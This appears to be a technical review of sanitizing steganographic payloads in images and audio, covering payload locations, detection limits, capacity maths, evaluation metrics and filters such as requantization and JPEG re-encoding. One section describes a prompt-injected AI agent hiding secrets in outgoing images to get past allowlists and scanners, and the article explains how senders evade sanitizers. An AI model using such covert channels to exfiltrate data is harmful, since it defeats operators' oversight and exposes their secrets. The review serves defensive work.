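# Destroying hidden payloads in images and audio by re-encoding, compression and regeneration

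## Hidden payloads, and why destroy them without detecting them first

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking object so that only the intended reader notices it. On computers the object is often a media file. *Example of a Payload Delivered Through Steganography* (Mertens, 2025) lists photographs and audio clips among its examples. The file is the carrier, and the hidden message is the payload, which a sender puts in and a receiver takes out.

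Most serious schemes also need a key, a secret that sender and receiver share beforehand. The key may decide which pixels hold the message, or in what order to read them, so that someone who knows the scheme but lacks the key cannot read the message. Senders usually encrypt the payload as well, which makes its bits look random. Frants and Agaian (2025), in *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways*, describe this process for carriers that a generative model produces. The sender computes X = G(M, K), where M is the message, K the key and X the finished image. The receiver computes M′ = E(X, K), and the scheme works if M′ matches M. A sanitizer replaces X with an altered file f(X) before it reaches the receiver. It succeeds if E(f(X), K) is unreadable and f(X) is still a good picture.

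Watermarking uses many of the same techniques as steganography, but to hide a mark that identifies a file's origin or owner. The mark's existence can be public, but it has to survive compression, cropping and format changes, so designers keep it short and add redundancy, such as repetition. A steganographer puts secrecy first, often wants to hide a lot of data too, and will accept a fragile payload to do so. Classical steganographic payloads are much smaller than their carriers, but *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026) describes newer schemes that hide one image inside another of comparable size. A steganographer who expects a sanitizer to alter the file can shorten the payload and use watermarking methods to help it survive.

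### Where a payload can sit

The crudest hiding place is the structure of the file. Stevens (2025), in *Steganography Analysis With pngdump.py*, explains that a PNG image is a header followed by a series of chunks. Viewers skip optional chunks that they do not recognise and generally ignore anything after the end of the picture, so either spot can hold arbitrary data. So can metadata fields, which normally record details such as the camera model and the time of the shot. The Duqu malware, which researchers discovered in 2011, sent out encrypted data appended to a JPG file. Virus Bulletin's *How It Works* (2016) calls this trick easy to block with content filters, since the data sits outside the picture. Yet only 4 of 61 virus scanners flagged a PNG that Mertens analysed, which had malicious Python code appended without any obfuscation. A program that rebuilds the file from its pixels alone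 removes such a payload.

The textbook place to hide a payload is in the low-order bits. Suppose a grey pixel has brightness 180 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is 10110100 in binary. To store a 1, the sender changes the last digit to 1, which gives 10110101, or 181. To store a 0, the sender leaves the pixel alone. The receiver reads off the last digit. The eye can't tell 180 from 181, and with a random-looking payload about half the pixels already end in the right digit and need no change. A colour image has three such values per pixel, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels can carry 3 million bits, or 375 kilobytes. Audio works the same way, and in a 16-bit recording changing the last bit shifts a sample by only one level in 65,536. The sender can also use the second-lowest bit, where a change alters the pixel by 2 instead of 1. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel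 Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, points out that a defence that destroys only the lowest bit is useless against anyone who has read its design.

A sender can hide bits in the frequency coefficients that a JPEG file stores instead of pixel values. The encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat tone to fine checkerboard, and rounds the weights to get the coefficients. Slightly changing a coefficient spreads the change thinly over all 64 pixels of the block. For hiding data in audio, Metere lists tones above 20 kHz, which people cannot hear, and narrow tones much quieter than the surrounding sound. A sender can also turn data into audible tones and pass the result off as music or noise.

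Neural networks that learn to hide data rarely fit neatly into either the pixel or the frequency scheme, because training determines where the bits go, but they work well. In tests reported in *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best network, DeepMIH, hid whole images in photographs at a PSNR of 44 dB, a difference that is very hard to see, and the receiver recovered the hidden image at nearly 48 dB.

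The newest place to hide a payload is the randomness inside a generative model. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A sender can let the encrypted payload select the starting noise, and because encrypted bits look random, the resulting picture can look like any other output of the model. The receiver, who has the same model and key, runs the process backwards, estimates the starting noise and reads the bits from it. The estimate is never exact, but according to *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* (2025), the secret's coding tolerates the errors. Pulsar, which Frants and Agaian take as their test case, instead uses the noise that the model adds during sampling, and wraps the message in an error-correcting code so that it can still be decoded correctly after moderate damage. *PRoADS* (2026) places the message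 in the initial noise of an audio diffusion model.

Some channels lie outside any single file. A sender can send ten distinguishable images in 3,628,800 different orders, so the choice of order can carry almost 22 bits. Metere counts this among the channels that a filter on pixels never touches. The overall brightness of each image in a series is another such channel.

### Detecting payloads or destroying them

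The obvious defence is to detect payloads and block the files that contain them. Research on detection, called steganalysis, has produced detectors that are excellent under the right conditions. Sun and colleagues tested eight of them against twelve hiding schemes. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of payloads it finds with the share of its alarms that are genuine, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. When training and test images came from the same scheme and the same photo collection, the two best detectors, StegNet and SiaStegNet, averaged above 0.99 on hidden images and about 0.97 on hidden text. They needed roughly 1.5 milliseconds per image and half an hour of training, while hiding networks took up to 153 hours to train.

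Detectors' scores can drop sharply on hiding schemes they were not trained on. StegNet reached an F1 of 0.98 on StegFormer, the scheme it was trained on, but only 0.06 on DeepMIH and 0.01 on two others. On a test set that is half clean and half loaded, an F1 of 0.01 means that the detector finds at most about one payload in a hundred. A detector trained on one diffusion scheme did better, scoring between 0.86 and 0.88 on three unrelated schemes. But when detectors were trained on hidden images and tested on hidden text, or the reverse, they averaged between 0.10 and 0.30.

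Detectors can miss even a known scheme when the photographs come from a different collection. Four detectors that had scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on one scheme fell to 0.03 or lower on the same scheme in another collection. Steganalysts call this cover-source mismatch (CSM). *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a standing problem of the field, because each processing step changes a photo's statistics, and the detector has learned those statistics along with the traces of the payload. Sun and colleagues mostly tested single detectors, and they acknowledge that several together would catch more. Each detector would still need examples of the scheme it is meant to catch.

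Generated carriers add a more basic problem for detection. A detector normally learns from pairs of images, a clean photograph and the same photograph with a payload, but an image generated with its payload has no clean version. Frants and Agaian give two more reasons not to rely on detection. Several diffusion schemes deliberately keep their noise close to the distribution the model expects, which weakens statistical tests, and the schemes change faster than anyone can retrain detectors at scale.

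In tests by Sun and colleagues, however, the diffusion scheme CRoSS was among the easiest to detect, with F1 at or near 1 for most detectors. Those tests compared the generated images with fixed originals, which CRoSS had altered heavily (PSNR under 20 dB), so they are weak evidence about a sender who never had an original.

For sound, Metere makes the stronger claim that telling real audio from data rendered as audible tones is in general intractable for a classifier, and that false alarms on ordinary music would be enough to rule out using one. He does not measure this, so his claim is better read as a reason for caution than as an established limit.

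A sanitizer alters every file, so it needs no examples of the hiding scheme and doesn't have to determine which files contain payloads. But photographs with no payload also lose a little quality, and some files, such as medical scans or evidence, may have to stay unaltered.

Detection has advantages over sanitizing every file. A detector leaves innocent files unchanged, and its alarm alerts the operator to an attempted attack, which can matter more than stopping that one payload. If a sanitizer destroys the payload silently, nobody learns that there was an attacker, who can try again with a better scheme. Some carriers can also be detected with a very simple check. The malware sample that Stevens examined, for example, had a header specifying an image 31,744 pixels wide and one pixel high.

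Still, alarms are useful only if they are rare. A platform that screens a million clean images a day with a false-positive rate of 1% gets 10,000 false alarms, a problem hidden by the balanced test sets used in research. An operator can combine the two defences by running a detector on the original file to raise alarms and sanitizing the file whatever the result. The evidence rules out sanitizing only the files that the detector flags, because any scheme unknown to the detector would then get through untouched.

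### Files coming in and files going out

A sanitizer can sit at a gateway and clean files on their way into an organisation. The threat there is mostly malware that arrives inside images. The image usually does nothing by itself; a small program already on the victim's machine fetches it, extracts the hidden code and runs it. *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's catalogue of attack techniques, names several groups and tools that have used images this way, including Andariel, which hid executables in PNG files, and APT37, which sent its targets images with embedded attack code. *A Comprehensive Pattern-based Overview of Stegomalware* reviewed 106 cases and found that known malware uses only a small set of hiding methods, which helps simple sanitizers, at least for now.

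*Steganography Secrets* (Malimban, 2026), a report from the email-security company Cofense, describes current campaigns that deliver remote-access tools and information stealers through image-hosting sites. Attackers have also used audio. The Hacker News reported that a tampered version of the Python package telnyx used audio steganography to deliver a data-harvesting program. Cleaning files at a gateway has official precedent. The publications list of the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, includes guidance from February 2018 on inspecting and sanitizing PNG files and Exif metadata.

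The other place is the output of an AI agent, a language model that can call tools and send messages on its own. Agents now produce charts, screenshots and synthesized speech as well as text. Metere assumes that an attacker has already compromised the agent through a poisoned tool result, a malicious add-on or a web page with planted instructions, and wants it to smuggle out a secret. Operators usually have an allowlist, which limits where the agent can send things, and a content scanner, which looks for recognisable secrets such as passwords. An ordinary-looking chart sent to an approved address passes both, even if its low-order bits hide the secret.

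Incoming malware and outgoing secrets differ in size. Malware hidden in an image may need many kilobytes, and a few wrong bits can stop it from running. A secret can be tiny. A 256-bit encryption key would fit more than 11,000 times into the lowest bits of the one-megapixel picture described above, so a filter on outgoing files has to destroy almost all of the channel to make the rest useless. As Metere concedes, an agent can always signal one bit by sending or withholding a file, so the defender can realistically aim only to reduce the hidden data rate until stealing a key or a customer record takes too long to be worthwhile.

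### The threat model

The operator of the sanitizer does not know the sender's scheme, does not have the key and cannot run the receiver's decoder to check whether the payload is gone. Frants and Agaian therefore frame the task as an optimisation over all alterations whose visible distortion stays under a set limit. The goal is to find the one that makes decoding fail most often, averaged over a set of decoders the sender might plausibly be using. The difficulty is that a sanitizer can do very well on average over the decoders its designer thought of and fail completely against one the designer left out. Researchers who test a sanitizer do have the decoder, so they can report the share of payload bits that come out wrong (the bit error rate) or the number of bits a sender could still get through reliably (the residual capacity).

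The sender may know the sanitizer. Cryptographers have long assumed that an opponent knows how a system works and lacks only the key, and the same caution applies here. Published work differs on how much knowledge to assume. Sun and colleagues assume the sender has partial knowledge of common processing, such as resizing and compression, and can simulate it while training a hiding network. Metere goes further and assumes the sender knows that the defence exists and can pick an encoding to evade it, but cannot change the filter's code or settings. A fully adaptive sender knows which sanitizer is in use and designs the payload to survive it.

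An operator could not keep the sanitizer's workings secret for long. Anyone who can pass a file through it and compare the result with the original can start to work out what it does, and Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons were enough to help a hiding network adapt to a social-media platform's compression. The only thing an operator can reliably keep from the sender is a new random choice for each file, such as how strongly to compress it.

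## How to measure whether a payload has been destroyed

To measure the bit error rate, p, a researcher hides known bits in a carrier, cleans the file and compares the decoder's output with the original bits. Guessing gets half of a random payload right, so a decoder that recovers no information has p = 0.5. A rate above 0.5 does not help the defender, because at p = 0.9 the receiver can flip every bit and have 90% of them right.

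### What a given error rate leaves

Suppose the sanitizer flips each embedded bit with the same probability p, independently of the others and regardless of whether the bit is a 0 or a 1. With the best possible code, the residual capacity per embedded bit is then

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the binary entropy, which measures the receiver's uncertainty about whether a given bit flipped. It rises from 0 at p = 0 to one bit at p = 0.5. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the general version for an alphabet of q symbols, log q − h(p) − p log(q − 1), which reduces to 1 − H(p) when q is 2. It also gives an upper limit of nC bits for n uses of a channel, so a sender needs at least 256/C embedded bits to get a 256-bit encryption key through.

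| Error rate p | Capacity per embedded bit | Embedded bits needed for a 256-bit key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 920 |
| 0.4365 | 0.012 | 22,000 |
| 0.48 | 0.0012 | 222,000 |

Senders can tolerate such error rates with error-correcting codes, which use several embedded bits for each message bit. In the simplest code, the sender repeats every bit and the receiver takes a majority vote. At p = 0.2, fifteen copies reduce the error rate from 20% to 0.4%. At p = 0.48, the sender needs about 3,400 copies to reduce it to 1%. An 8,192-byte payload has 65,536 embedded bits, enough for 19 message bits at that rate. Repetition is inefficient, since the formula gives a limit of about 76 message bits for any code. Better codes get closer to the corresponding limit as payloads grow longer.

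When the error rate p is near 0.5, the formula simplifies to C ≈ 2.9 × (0.5 − p)². Halving the distance between p and 0.5 cuts the capacity to a quarter, but the capacity reaches zero only at p = 0.5. A sender can make up for a low capacity by using a large carrier. The one-megapixel colour picture from the previous section has 3 million low-order bits. At p = 0.48, they can still carry about 3,460 message bits, enough for thirteen 256-bit keys. To leave room for less than one key, the sanitizer has to raise the error rate above roughly 0.4946.

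A small test cannot distinguish 0.4946 from 0.5. The standard error of a measured rate near 0.5 is 0.5/√N for N independent test bits, so with 10,000 bits it is 0.005, about as large as the difference between the two rates.

The capacity is how much data a sender could get through if they knew roughly how bad the channel was and chose an error-correcting code to match. A sender who expected no sanitizer and used no code will lose the message at much lower error rates, so testing with such a sender can make a weak sanitizer look strong.

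### A pass mark that is too low

Robinette, Moyer and Johnson (2023) encountered this problem with audio in *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models*. Their sanitizer, DM-SUDS, adds noise to a file and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the payload as well. They tested it mainly on images, but for an audio case study they hid a sentence from Shakespeare's *Twelfth Night* in each of 250 clips from UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 city sounds of under four seconds each. They cleaned the clips with a publicly available model that generates music.

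The tests covered three ways of hiding the text. The first wrote it into the least significant bits. The second used spread spectrum, which spreads each bit over many samples as a faint, noise-like pattern. The third changed wavelet coefficients, which describe a sound at several time scales. Before cleaning, the decoders recovered every bit correctly. The table gives the error rates after cleaning and the capacity that each rate would leave if the errors were symmetric and independent.

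| Hiding method | Error rate after cleaning | Capacity per embedded bit | Reported removal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least significant bit | 0.4901 | 0.0003 | 0.9273 |
| Spread spectrum | 0.4365 | 0.012 | 0.8647 |
| Wavelet | 0.4851 | 0.0006 | 0.9274 |

The removal rate is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the error rate. It is 0 for a perfect or perfectly inverted copy and 1 at p = 0.5. Robinette and colleagues take it from Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who trained a small network to remove copyright watermarks in *Real-time attacks on robust watermarking tools in the wild by CNN*. They call a message destroyed when the error rate exceeds 0.2, or a removal rate above 0.4.

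Flipping 20% of the bits (p = 0.2) garbles plain text, but a message with enough repetition survives it. An eight-bit character has only a 17% chance of arriving intact at that error rate. If the sender repeats every bit fifteen times and the receiver takes the majority value, 97% of the characters arrive intact. A four-second mono recording at 44,100 samples a second has 176,400 low-order bits. A sanitizer that only just met a criterion of p = 0.2 would leave a capacity of about 49,000 of them, or six kilobytes, which is enough for many encryption keys or a small script.

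DM-SUDS did far better than its own criterion required, so the low pass mark doesn't count against the sanitizer. It is hard to say how much better, because English text doesn't have equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The spread-spectrum figure looks like a leak of about one bit in 86, but that imbalance means it may not be a leak. In the usual eight-bit code, the play's first line, "If music be the food of love, play on", has 133 ones among its 296 bits. A broken decoder that outputs only zeros would have an error rate of 0.449 on that line without receiving any information.

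The same average could also hide a serious failure. If the payload survived intact in 32 of the 250 clips, about one in eight, and the other 218 decoded with an error rate of exactly 0.5, the mean error rate would be 0.436 and the mean removal rate 0.872, both close to the published figures. For the other two methods, the reported removal rates are lower than the mean error rates imply (0.98 and 0.97), which can only happen if some clips had error rates above 0.5 and others below. With short payloads, error rates vary like that by chance. Random, balanced payloads and an error rate for each file would have resolved the ambiguity.

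Frants and Agaian use a much higher threshold in their test on the image scheme Pulsar, counting decoding as a success up to an error rate of 0.48. They chose 0.48 because Pulsar's own error correction failed at that point. A lower threshold would have made little sense, since even untouched files decoded with an average error rate of 0.2881. But the threshold is specific to Pulsar's code, and by the capacity formula, a sender with a slower code could still get some data through at 0.48 and slightly above.

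### Mutual information

Error rates mislead when errors are lopsided or when a decoder has a favourite output. Metere avoids both problems by tabulating each sent bit X against the received bit Y over many trials and computing their mutual information,

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))],

summed over the four combinations of sent and received values. This is the number of bits by which seeing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. If Y has nothing to do with X, then p(x,y) equals p(x)p(y), every logarithm is 0 and so is the sum.

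Metere criticizes the common practice of computing capacity from accuracy because it tends to show a small leak even when the payload has been destroyed. Random fluctuation of the error rate p around 0.5, in either direction, always raises the estimate 1 − H(p) above 0. For example, if a sanitizer has wiped the payload and the decoder outputs 0 every time, a random test set with 480 ones in 1,000 bits gives an error rate of 0.48. The formula then reports a leak of 0.0012 bits per test bit, although the mutual information is exactly 0.

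The shortcut can also understate a leak. Suppose every 0 arrives intact but 60% of the 1s turn into 0s. With equal numbers of each, the error rate is 0.3 and the shortcut gives 0.12 bits of information per payload bit. The actual mutual information is 0.24 bits, because any 1 that arrives must have been sent as a 1.

The raw estimate of mutual information runs high in small samples because chance makes X and Y look related even when they are not. The Miller-Madow correction subtracts (r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) for a table with r rows, c columns and N samples, and Metere sets any negative result to zero. For a two-by-two table over 1,000 bits, the correction is 0.0007, more than half the true capacity at p = 0.48.

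The correction removes the average bias but not the random variation between tests. If the decoder always gives the same output, the table has a single column, the correction vanishes and the estimate is exactly 0. If the decoder outputs a random mix of 0s and 1s, the corrected estimate will still be above zero in about a third of tests, even when the channel carries no information. A small real leak can also produce an estimate of zero. In one of Metere's audio tests, the receiver got 52.7% of the bits right on a channel that he lists as completely closed. Both results can be correct, but a reader would need the number of test bits and a confidence limit to know how much leakage an estimate of zero rules out.

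Pooling the bits of many files can make surviving payloads look destroyed. Turning a sound wave upside down is inaudible, but it inverts every bit of a simple spread-spectrum payload. If a sanitizer did this to a random half of all files, the pooled error rate would be 0.5 and the pooled mutual information would be zero. A sender could still get the payloads through by starting each one with a known bit, so the receiver would know whether to invert the rest. The removal rate is a better measure than mutual information here, provided the tester computes it file by file, because it would be 0 for every file.

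### Unreadable, undetectable or gone

A defender may want to make a message unreadable, make a watermark undetectable, or prevent any decoder from recovering the payload. A sanitizer can achieve one of these goals but not another, so each needs its own test.

Whole-message recovery is the share of files from which the receiver recovers the entire message, with the sender's error-correcting code in place. It works well as a measure for malware but poorly for stolen data, since half a customer list is still valuable. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), a study of covert channels in language-model output, therefore reports whole-message recovery, bit accuracy and the amount of output the decoder produces separately. Part of a message can leak even when the receiver fails to recover all of it. The bits a decoder produces may also be wrong, so bit accuracy needs a baseline such as the all-zeros decoder above.

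Detecting a mark is much easier than reading a message, because the detector only tests whether the file matches a known pattern more often than chance would allow. *Watermark attacks* (Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and Pun, 1999) puts the typical capacity of a watermark at 64 to 100 bits. For a 64-bit mark, a detector that accepts 42 or more matching bits wrongly flags fewer than 1% of clean files. If a sanitizer flips 20% of the bits, about 51 still match on average, and the detector finds the mark in more than 99% of files. The criterion of the DM-SUDS audio test would nevertheless count that mark as destroyed. Even if the sanitizer flips 40% of the bits, the detector finds the mark in about one in five files.

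With the same sanitizer and the same files, the choice of false-positive rate changes the result a great deal. If the detector may flag only one clean file in a million, it must require 51 matches, and it finds only about 60% of the marks at p = 0.2. *Evaluation of Security of ML-based Watermarking* (2024) fixes the false-acceptance rate at values between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ and counts missed marks when a watermark only signals its presence, but uses the bit error rate when the watermark carries a message. *Spread them Apart* (2025) reports both bit errors and true-positive rates, and *Statistical Model and Experiment of Reliability in Detecting Multi-bit Watermark*, by Nakamura, Tachibana and Kobayashi, computes bit errors, misses and false alarms as separate ratios. Bit errors from one experiment can't be compared with detection rates from another without knowing the length of the mark and the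 threshold.

No experiment can show that every possible decoder would fail. Mutual information between sent and decoded bits measures only what the tested decoder recovered, and a better decoder may recover more from the same file. A receiver can build one by retraining on cleaned files. *DiffuseTrace* (2024), a watermarking scheme for diffusion models, keeps the encoder fixed, applies noise, blur, colour changes and compression to marked images, and fine-tunes the decoder until it can read the messages from the altered versions. The processing had moved the hidden signal slightly from where the original decoder was trained to find it. An adaptive sender can likewise fine-tune a decoder on the output of a known sanitizer, so a test that runs only the original decoder may wrongly count a shifted payload as destroyed.

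Most tests also record each embedded bit as a 0 or a 1, even when the underlying reading was nearly a tie. A receiver can keep more information with a soft-decision decoder, which passes the strength of each reading to the error-correcting code so that doubtful bits get less weight. If the sanitizer acts like Gaussian noise much stronger than the payload, rounding each reading to 0 or 1 discards about 36% of the information. A receiver who kept the raw readings would then have about 119 bits of information from the 8,192-byte payload at p = 0.48, instead of the 76 left after rounding.

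No decoder can extract more information about the payload than the cleaned file contains. The mutual information between the payload and the cleaned file is therefore an upper limit for all decoders, and a value measured with any particular decoder is only a lower bound on it. To show that a payload is gone, a defender has to find an upper bound on the mutual information by analyzing the sanitizer. For example, if the sanitizer sets the lowest bit of every pixel to 0, nobody can recover a payload that was stored only in those bits. If the payload could be anywhere in the file, the defender needs a bound based on how much noise the sanitizer adds.

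### Whether the file is still usable

A sanitizer that replaces every picture with a grey rectangle passes all of these tests, so the tester also has to measure quality. Four measures are common for images.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is calculated from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. For 8-bit images it is 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), in decibels, and higher is better. Changing every value by 1 gives 48 dB, and changing every value by 2 gives 42 dB. PSNR does not depend on where the errors fall or on how they affect what the picture shows. If a sanitizer turns a 3 into an 8 on a scanned invoice of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels by switching 60 pixels from white to black, the PSNR is also 42 dB, even though the invoice now shows the wrong number.

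SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images, x and y, and averages the results. For each window it uses the mean brightness m, the variance s² and the covariance s_xy:

SSIM = (2m_x m_y + c₁)(2s_xy + c₂) / [(m_x² + m_y² + c₁)(s_x² + s_y² + c₂)].

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. SSIM compares local patterns, so it penalises lost texture more than a slight overall brightening. But the altered digit on the invoice would barely change the average score over a whole page.

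LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds two images through a neural network trained for vision and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. The weights given to those differences were fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. Identical images score 0, and lower is better.

Normalized correlation (NCC) subtracts each image's mean and measures how closely the remaining values rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Uniform changes in brightness and contrast don't affect it. If a sanitizer halves a photograph's contrast and adds 60 to every pixel value, the photograph looks washed out, but the NCC is still 1.

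Robinette and colleagues' criterion for images requires an NCC of at least 0.95 between the original and the cleaned picture, and at most 0.30 between the hidden picture and what the receiver recovers. They were right to require both, since it is easy to score well on one by sacrificing the other. But the quality threshold is generous. In one of their image tests, the cleaned pictures passed with an NCC of 0.96 even though their SSIM was only 0.75.

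The 0.30 correlation limit is lenient for the same reason as the error rate of 0.2. A picture recovered at that correlation may be unrecognisable, but a sender could hide other data instead. If the hidden values were independent Gaussian numbers, a correlation of 0.30 would preserve at least 0.07 bit of information in each, or more than 3,000 bits in a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. The criterion doesn't show whether a network built to hide pictures would carry such numbers equally well.

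Quality measures can also rank two sanitizers in opposite orders. When Frants and Agaian compared a light blur with JPEG compression at quality 70, the blur scored better on PSNR (38.4 against 37.5 dB) and SSIM (0.980 against 0.967). It scored worse on LPIPS, a measure fitted to human judgement (0.033 against 0.013, where lower is better). A designer who tuned a sanitizer on PSNR alone would therefore choose the blur.

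For audio, Robinette and colleagues relied on mean squared error alone, which was 0.0013 for the low-order-bit and spread-spectrum clips. If the samples ran from −1 to 1, that is equivalent to adding noise with a typical amplitude of 0.036. Loud street music might mask this noise, but the noise could drown out the hum of a distant air conditioner. An evaluation has to compare the error with the loudness of the recording, and preferably with what listeners hear.

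## Rewriting, compressing, resizing and adding noise to images

### Rebuilding the file

The simplest way to sanitize an image is to decode it to pixels and write a new file from them, which removes anything hidden in the structure of the old file. The program first has to find every image. In *Smudging the invisible ink*, Morley notes that images can also be embedded in Office documents, PDFs and emails, and that a GIF can contain several frames. Morley works for Glasswall, which sells software that rebuilds files in this way.

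Palette images need an extra step. These files store a table of up to 256 colours, and each pixel holds the number of a colour in the table. The order of the table does not affect the picture, so a sender can use it to hide up to 1,684 bits, or 210 bytes. Morley recommends shuffling the table at random, which does not reduce image quality. EzStego, a method from 1997, sorts the colours by brightness and hides each bit in the choice between two neighbours. Shuffling does not stop it, because the receiver sorts the table again.

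A lossless rewrite, such as decoding a PNG and saving it as a new PNG, leaves pixel payloads intact because the pixel values don't change. Payloads in JPEG coefficients also usually survive conversion to PNG. Rounding the decoded pixels to whole numbers shifts each coefficient by only about 0.3, so a receiver who repeats the JPEG calculation can recover the original coefficients. A sanitizer has to change the picture to destroy these payloads.

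### Rounding pixel values

Requantization rounds every colour value to a coarser set of levels. Metere tested it as a filter for images that an AI agent sends out. He hid bits in the blue channel of a 128 by 128 test image, in either the lowest bit (bit 0) or the one above it (bit 1). He then rounded all three channels to evenly spaced levels and read the same bit position back. Guessing would recover 50% of the bits.

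| Levels per channel | Bit 0 recovered | Bit 1 recovered | Largest change (out of 255) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 255 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 1 |
| 200 | 76.7% | 88.9% | 1 |
| 128 | 50.0% | 100.0% | 1 |
| 64 | 50.6% | 50.0% | 2 |
| 32 | 50.8% | 51.3% | 4 |
| 16 | 52.4% | 52.5% | 8 |

Reducing pixel values to 128 levels merges neighbouring values in pairs. For example, 180 and 181 both become 181, so the last binary digit no longer depends on the payload, but the digit above it stays the same. Reducing them to 64 levels merges about four neighbouring values at a time, and recovery of both payloads drops to chance. Pixel values then change by one on average, and the PSNR is about 46 dB.

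Metere made 64 levels the default. He concedes that a payload in bit 2 survives and that the sender can still hide data in average brightness and file order. Rounding to 32 levels would destroy a payload in bit 2, but he considers the result borderline visible in bright and mid-tone areas. The largest change to a pixel value also doubles with each additional bit removed.

Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the product, so these results come from the vendor. The test was also small, using one synthetic image of a colour gradient with a yellow patch, although a second test on several images gave much the same recovery rates. The 52.4% at 16 levels is probably due to chance, which would give an idea of how noisy the other figures are.

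The test also leaves out senders who know where the levels lie. They can put the payload into the choice of level, and the filter will pass it on undamaged. Metere explains the result by saying that any two values 2 apart end up on the same level, but this is not quite right. With 64 levels, 180 becomes 178 and 181 becomes 182, so the rounding turns a difference of 1 into a difference of 4. Both results end in the binary digit 0, so a decoder that reads only the last digit recovers nothing. Tests that check only fixed bit positions will therefore miss a payload hidden this way.

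Morley tested a cruder method, overwriting the lowest bit. He hid a key phrase in seven pictures, each in six file formats, using several techniques, and counted the overwriting as successful if the decoder no longer returned the exact phrase. It succeeded against all the payloads that used the lowest bit and no others.

Even the successes are doubtful. For the lossless full-colour formats, Morley reports an average change of 0.0039 of the full range, which is almost exactly one level per value. Setting the lowest bits to a fixed or random digit would change only about half of them, so the filter seems to have inverted nearly all of them. If so, a receiver could recover the phrase by inverting them back, even though the filtered images met Morley's pass mark.

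To reduce the damage to the picture, a designer might want to treat only some of the pixels. Metere gives a simple rule for what this costs:

recovery = 0.5 + 0.5 × untouched share.

The receiver reads every untouched bit correctly and guesses half of the others correctly, so if u is the untouched share, the recovery rate is u + (1 − u)/2, the same formula. When Metere rounded one randomly chosen colour channel of each pixel to 128 levels, two-thirds of the blue values stayed the same. The formula gives a recovery rate of 83.3% for bit 0, exactly what he measured. In another test, he rounded everything to 128 levels and a random quarter or half of the pixels to 64. For bit 1, the formula gives 87.5% and 75%, and he measured 87.8% and 75.5%.

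The rule understates the danger when the receiver can tell which values the filter skipped. Suppose a filter with 64 levels skips 1% of the values in a one-megapixel colour picture. Recovery of the lowest bits falls to 50.5%, and by the capacity formula they can still carry about 216 message bits. But every rounded value lies on one of the 64 levels, so the filter must have skipped any value between levels. The receiver can recognise about three-quarters of the 30,000 skipped values this way and read a correct payload bit from each, so a sanitizer should treat every value.

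### JPEG compression

JPEG also rounds, but it rounds the weights of wave patterns instead of the pixel values themselves. For each block of 8 by 8 brightness values, the encoder subtracts 128 from every value to get f(x,y) and calculates 64 coefficients:

F(u,v) = ¼ c(u) c(v) Σ f(x,y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16].

The sum runs over all 64 pixels, and c equals 1/√2 when its index is 0, and 1 otherwise. The indices u and v, from 0 to 7, determine how quickly the pattern varies across and down the block. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step from a table, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. The decoder multiplies each stored number by its step and adds up the patterns. Fine patterns generally have larger steps because the eye is less sensitive to them, and the quality setting scales the whole table.

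With a step of 10, a coefficient of 43 is divided to give 4.3, which rounds to 4, so the decoder gets 40. A coefficient of 44 also becomes 40, so a payload that changed 43 to 44 is lost. If the sender had instead changed 43 to 63, the decoder would get 60 and the receiver could still read the difference. Small changes also survive when they cross a rounding boundary, as when 44 is changed to 46, because 44 becomes 40 and 46 becomes 50.

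A payload in the lowest bits of the pixels is unlikely to survive JPEG compression. Changing one pixel by 1 changes each coefficient by at most 0.25, while rounding the coefficients to multiples of 10 typically introduces an error of about 3. If all the coefficients of a detailed block have errors of that size, each decoded pixel is also off by about 3, which makes its lowest bit close to random.

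Encoders usually discard some colour detail too. Most split the picture into brightness and two colour channels, and often store the colour channels at half the width and height, which is known as chroma subsampling. Sun and colleagues tested this with the JPEG quality at 100 to keep other losses small. None of the text-hiding networks recovered a complete message, although three had recovered most messages from unprocessed files. This suggests that the networks had put much of the payload into fine colour detail.

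Re-encoding as JPEG is less effective on pictures that are already JPEGs. In Morley's tests, a round trip through JPEG at quality 95 changed the pixel values of full-colour PNG pictures by 1.6 levels on average, but those of JPEG pictures by only 0.2. The coefficients of a JPEG are already multiples of its quantization steps. If the sanitizer uses the same steps, a payload in the coefficients survives almost undamaged. With a step of 10, for example, a coefficient of 40 is stored as 4 and restored to 40. The sanitizer can prevent this by using different steps, or by cropping a few rows and columns so that the new blocks straddle the old ones.

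Morley nevertheless found that the round trip corrupted the phrase in every case, and he recommends it as the best general method. But his hidden phrases seem to have had no error correction. Without error correction, a 1% error rate corrupts about 80% of 20-character phrases.

### Resizing, blur and noise

When a program halves the width and height of a picture, it replaces each group of four pixels with an average. Three-quarters of the values disappear, and the last digit of an average is only weakly related to the last digit of any one pixel. Enlarging the picture again does not restore the lost detail. Sun and colleagues shrank pictures to 75% of their width and height and enlarged them again. Several networks that hide whole images then recovered the hidden images at a PSNR of only 6 to 10 dB, and the text-hiding networks recovered no complete messages.

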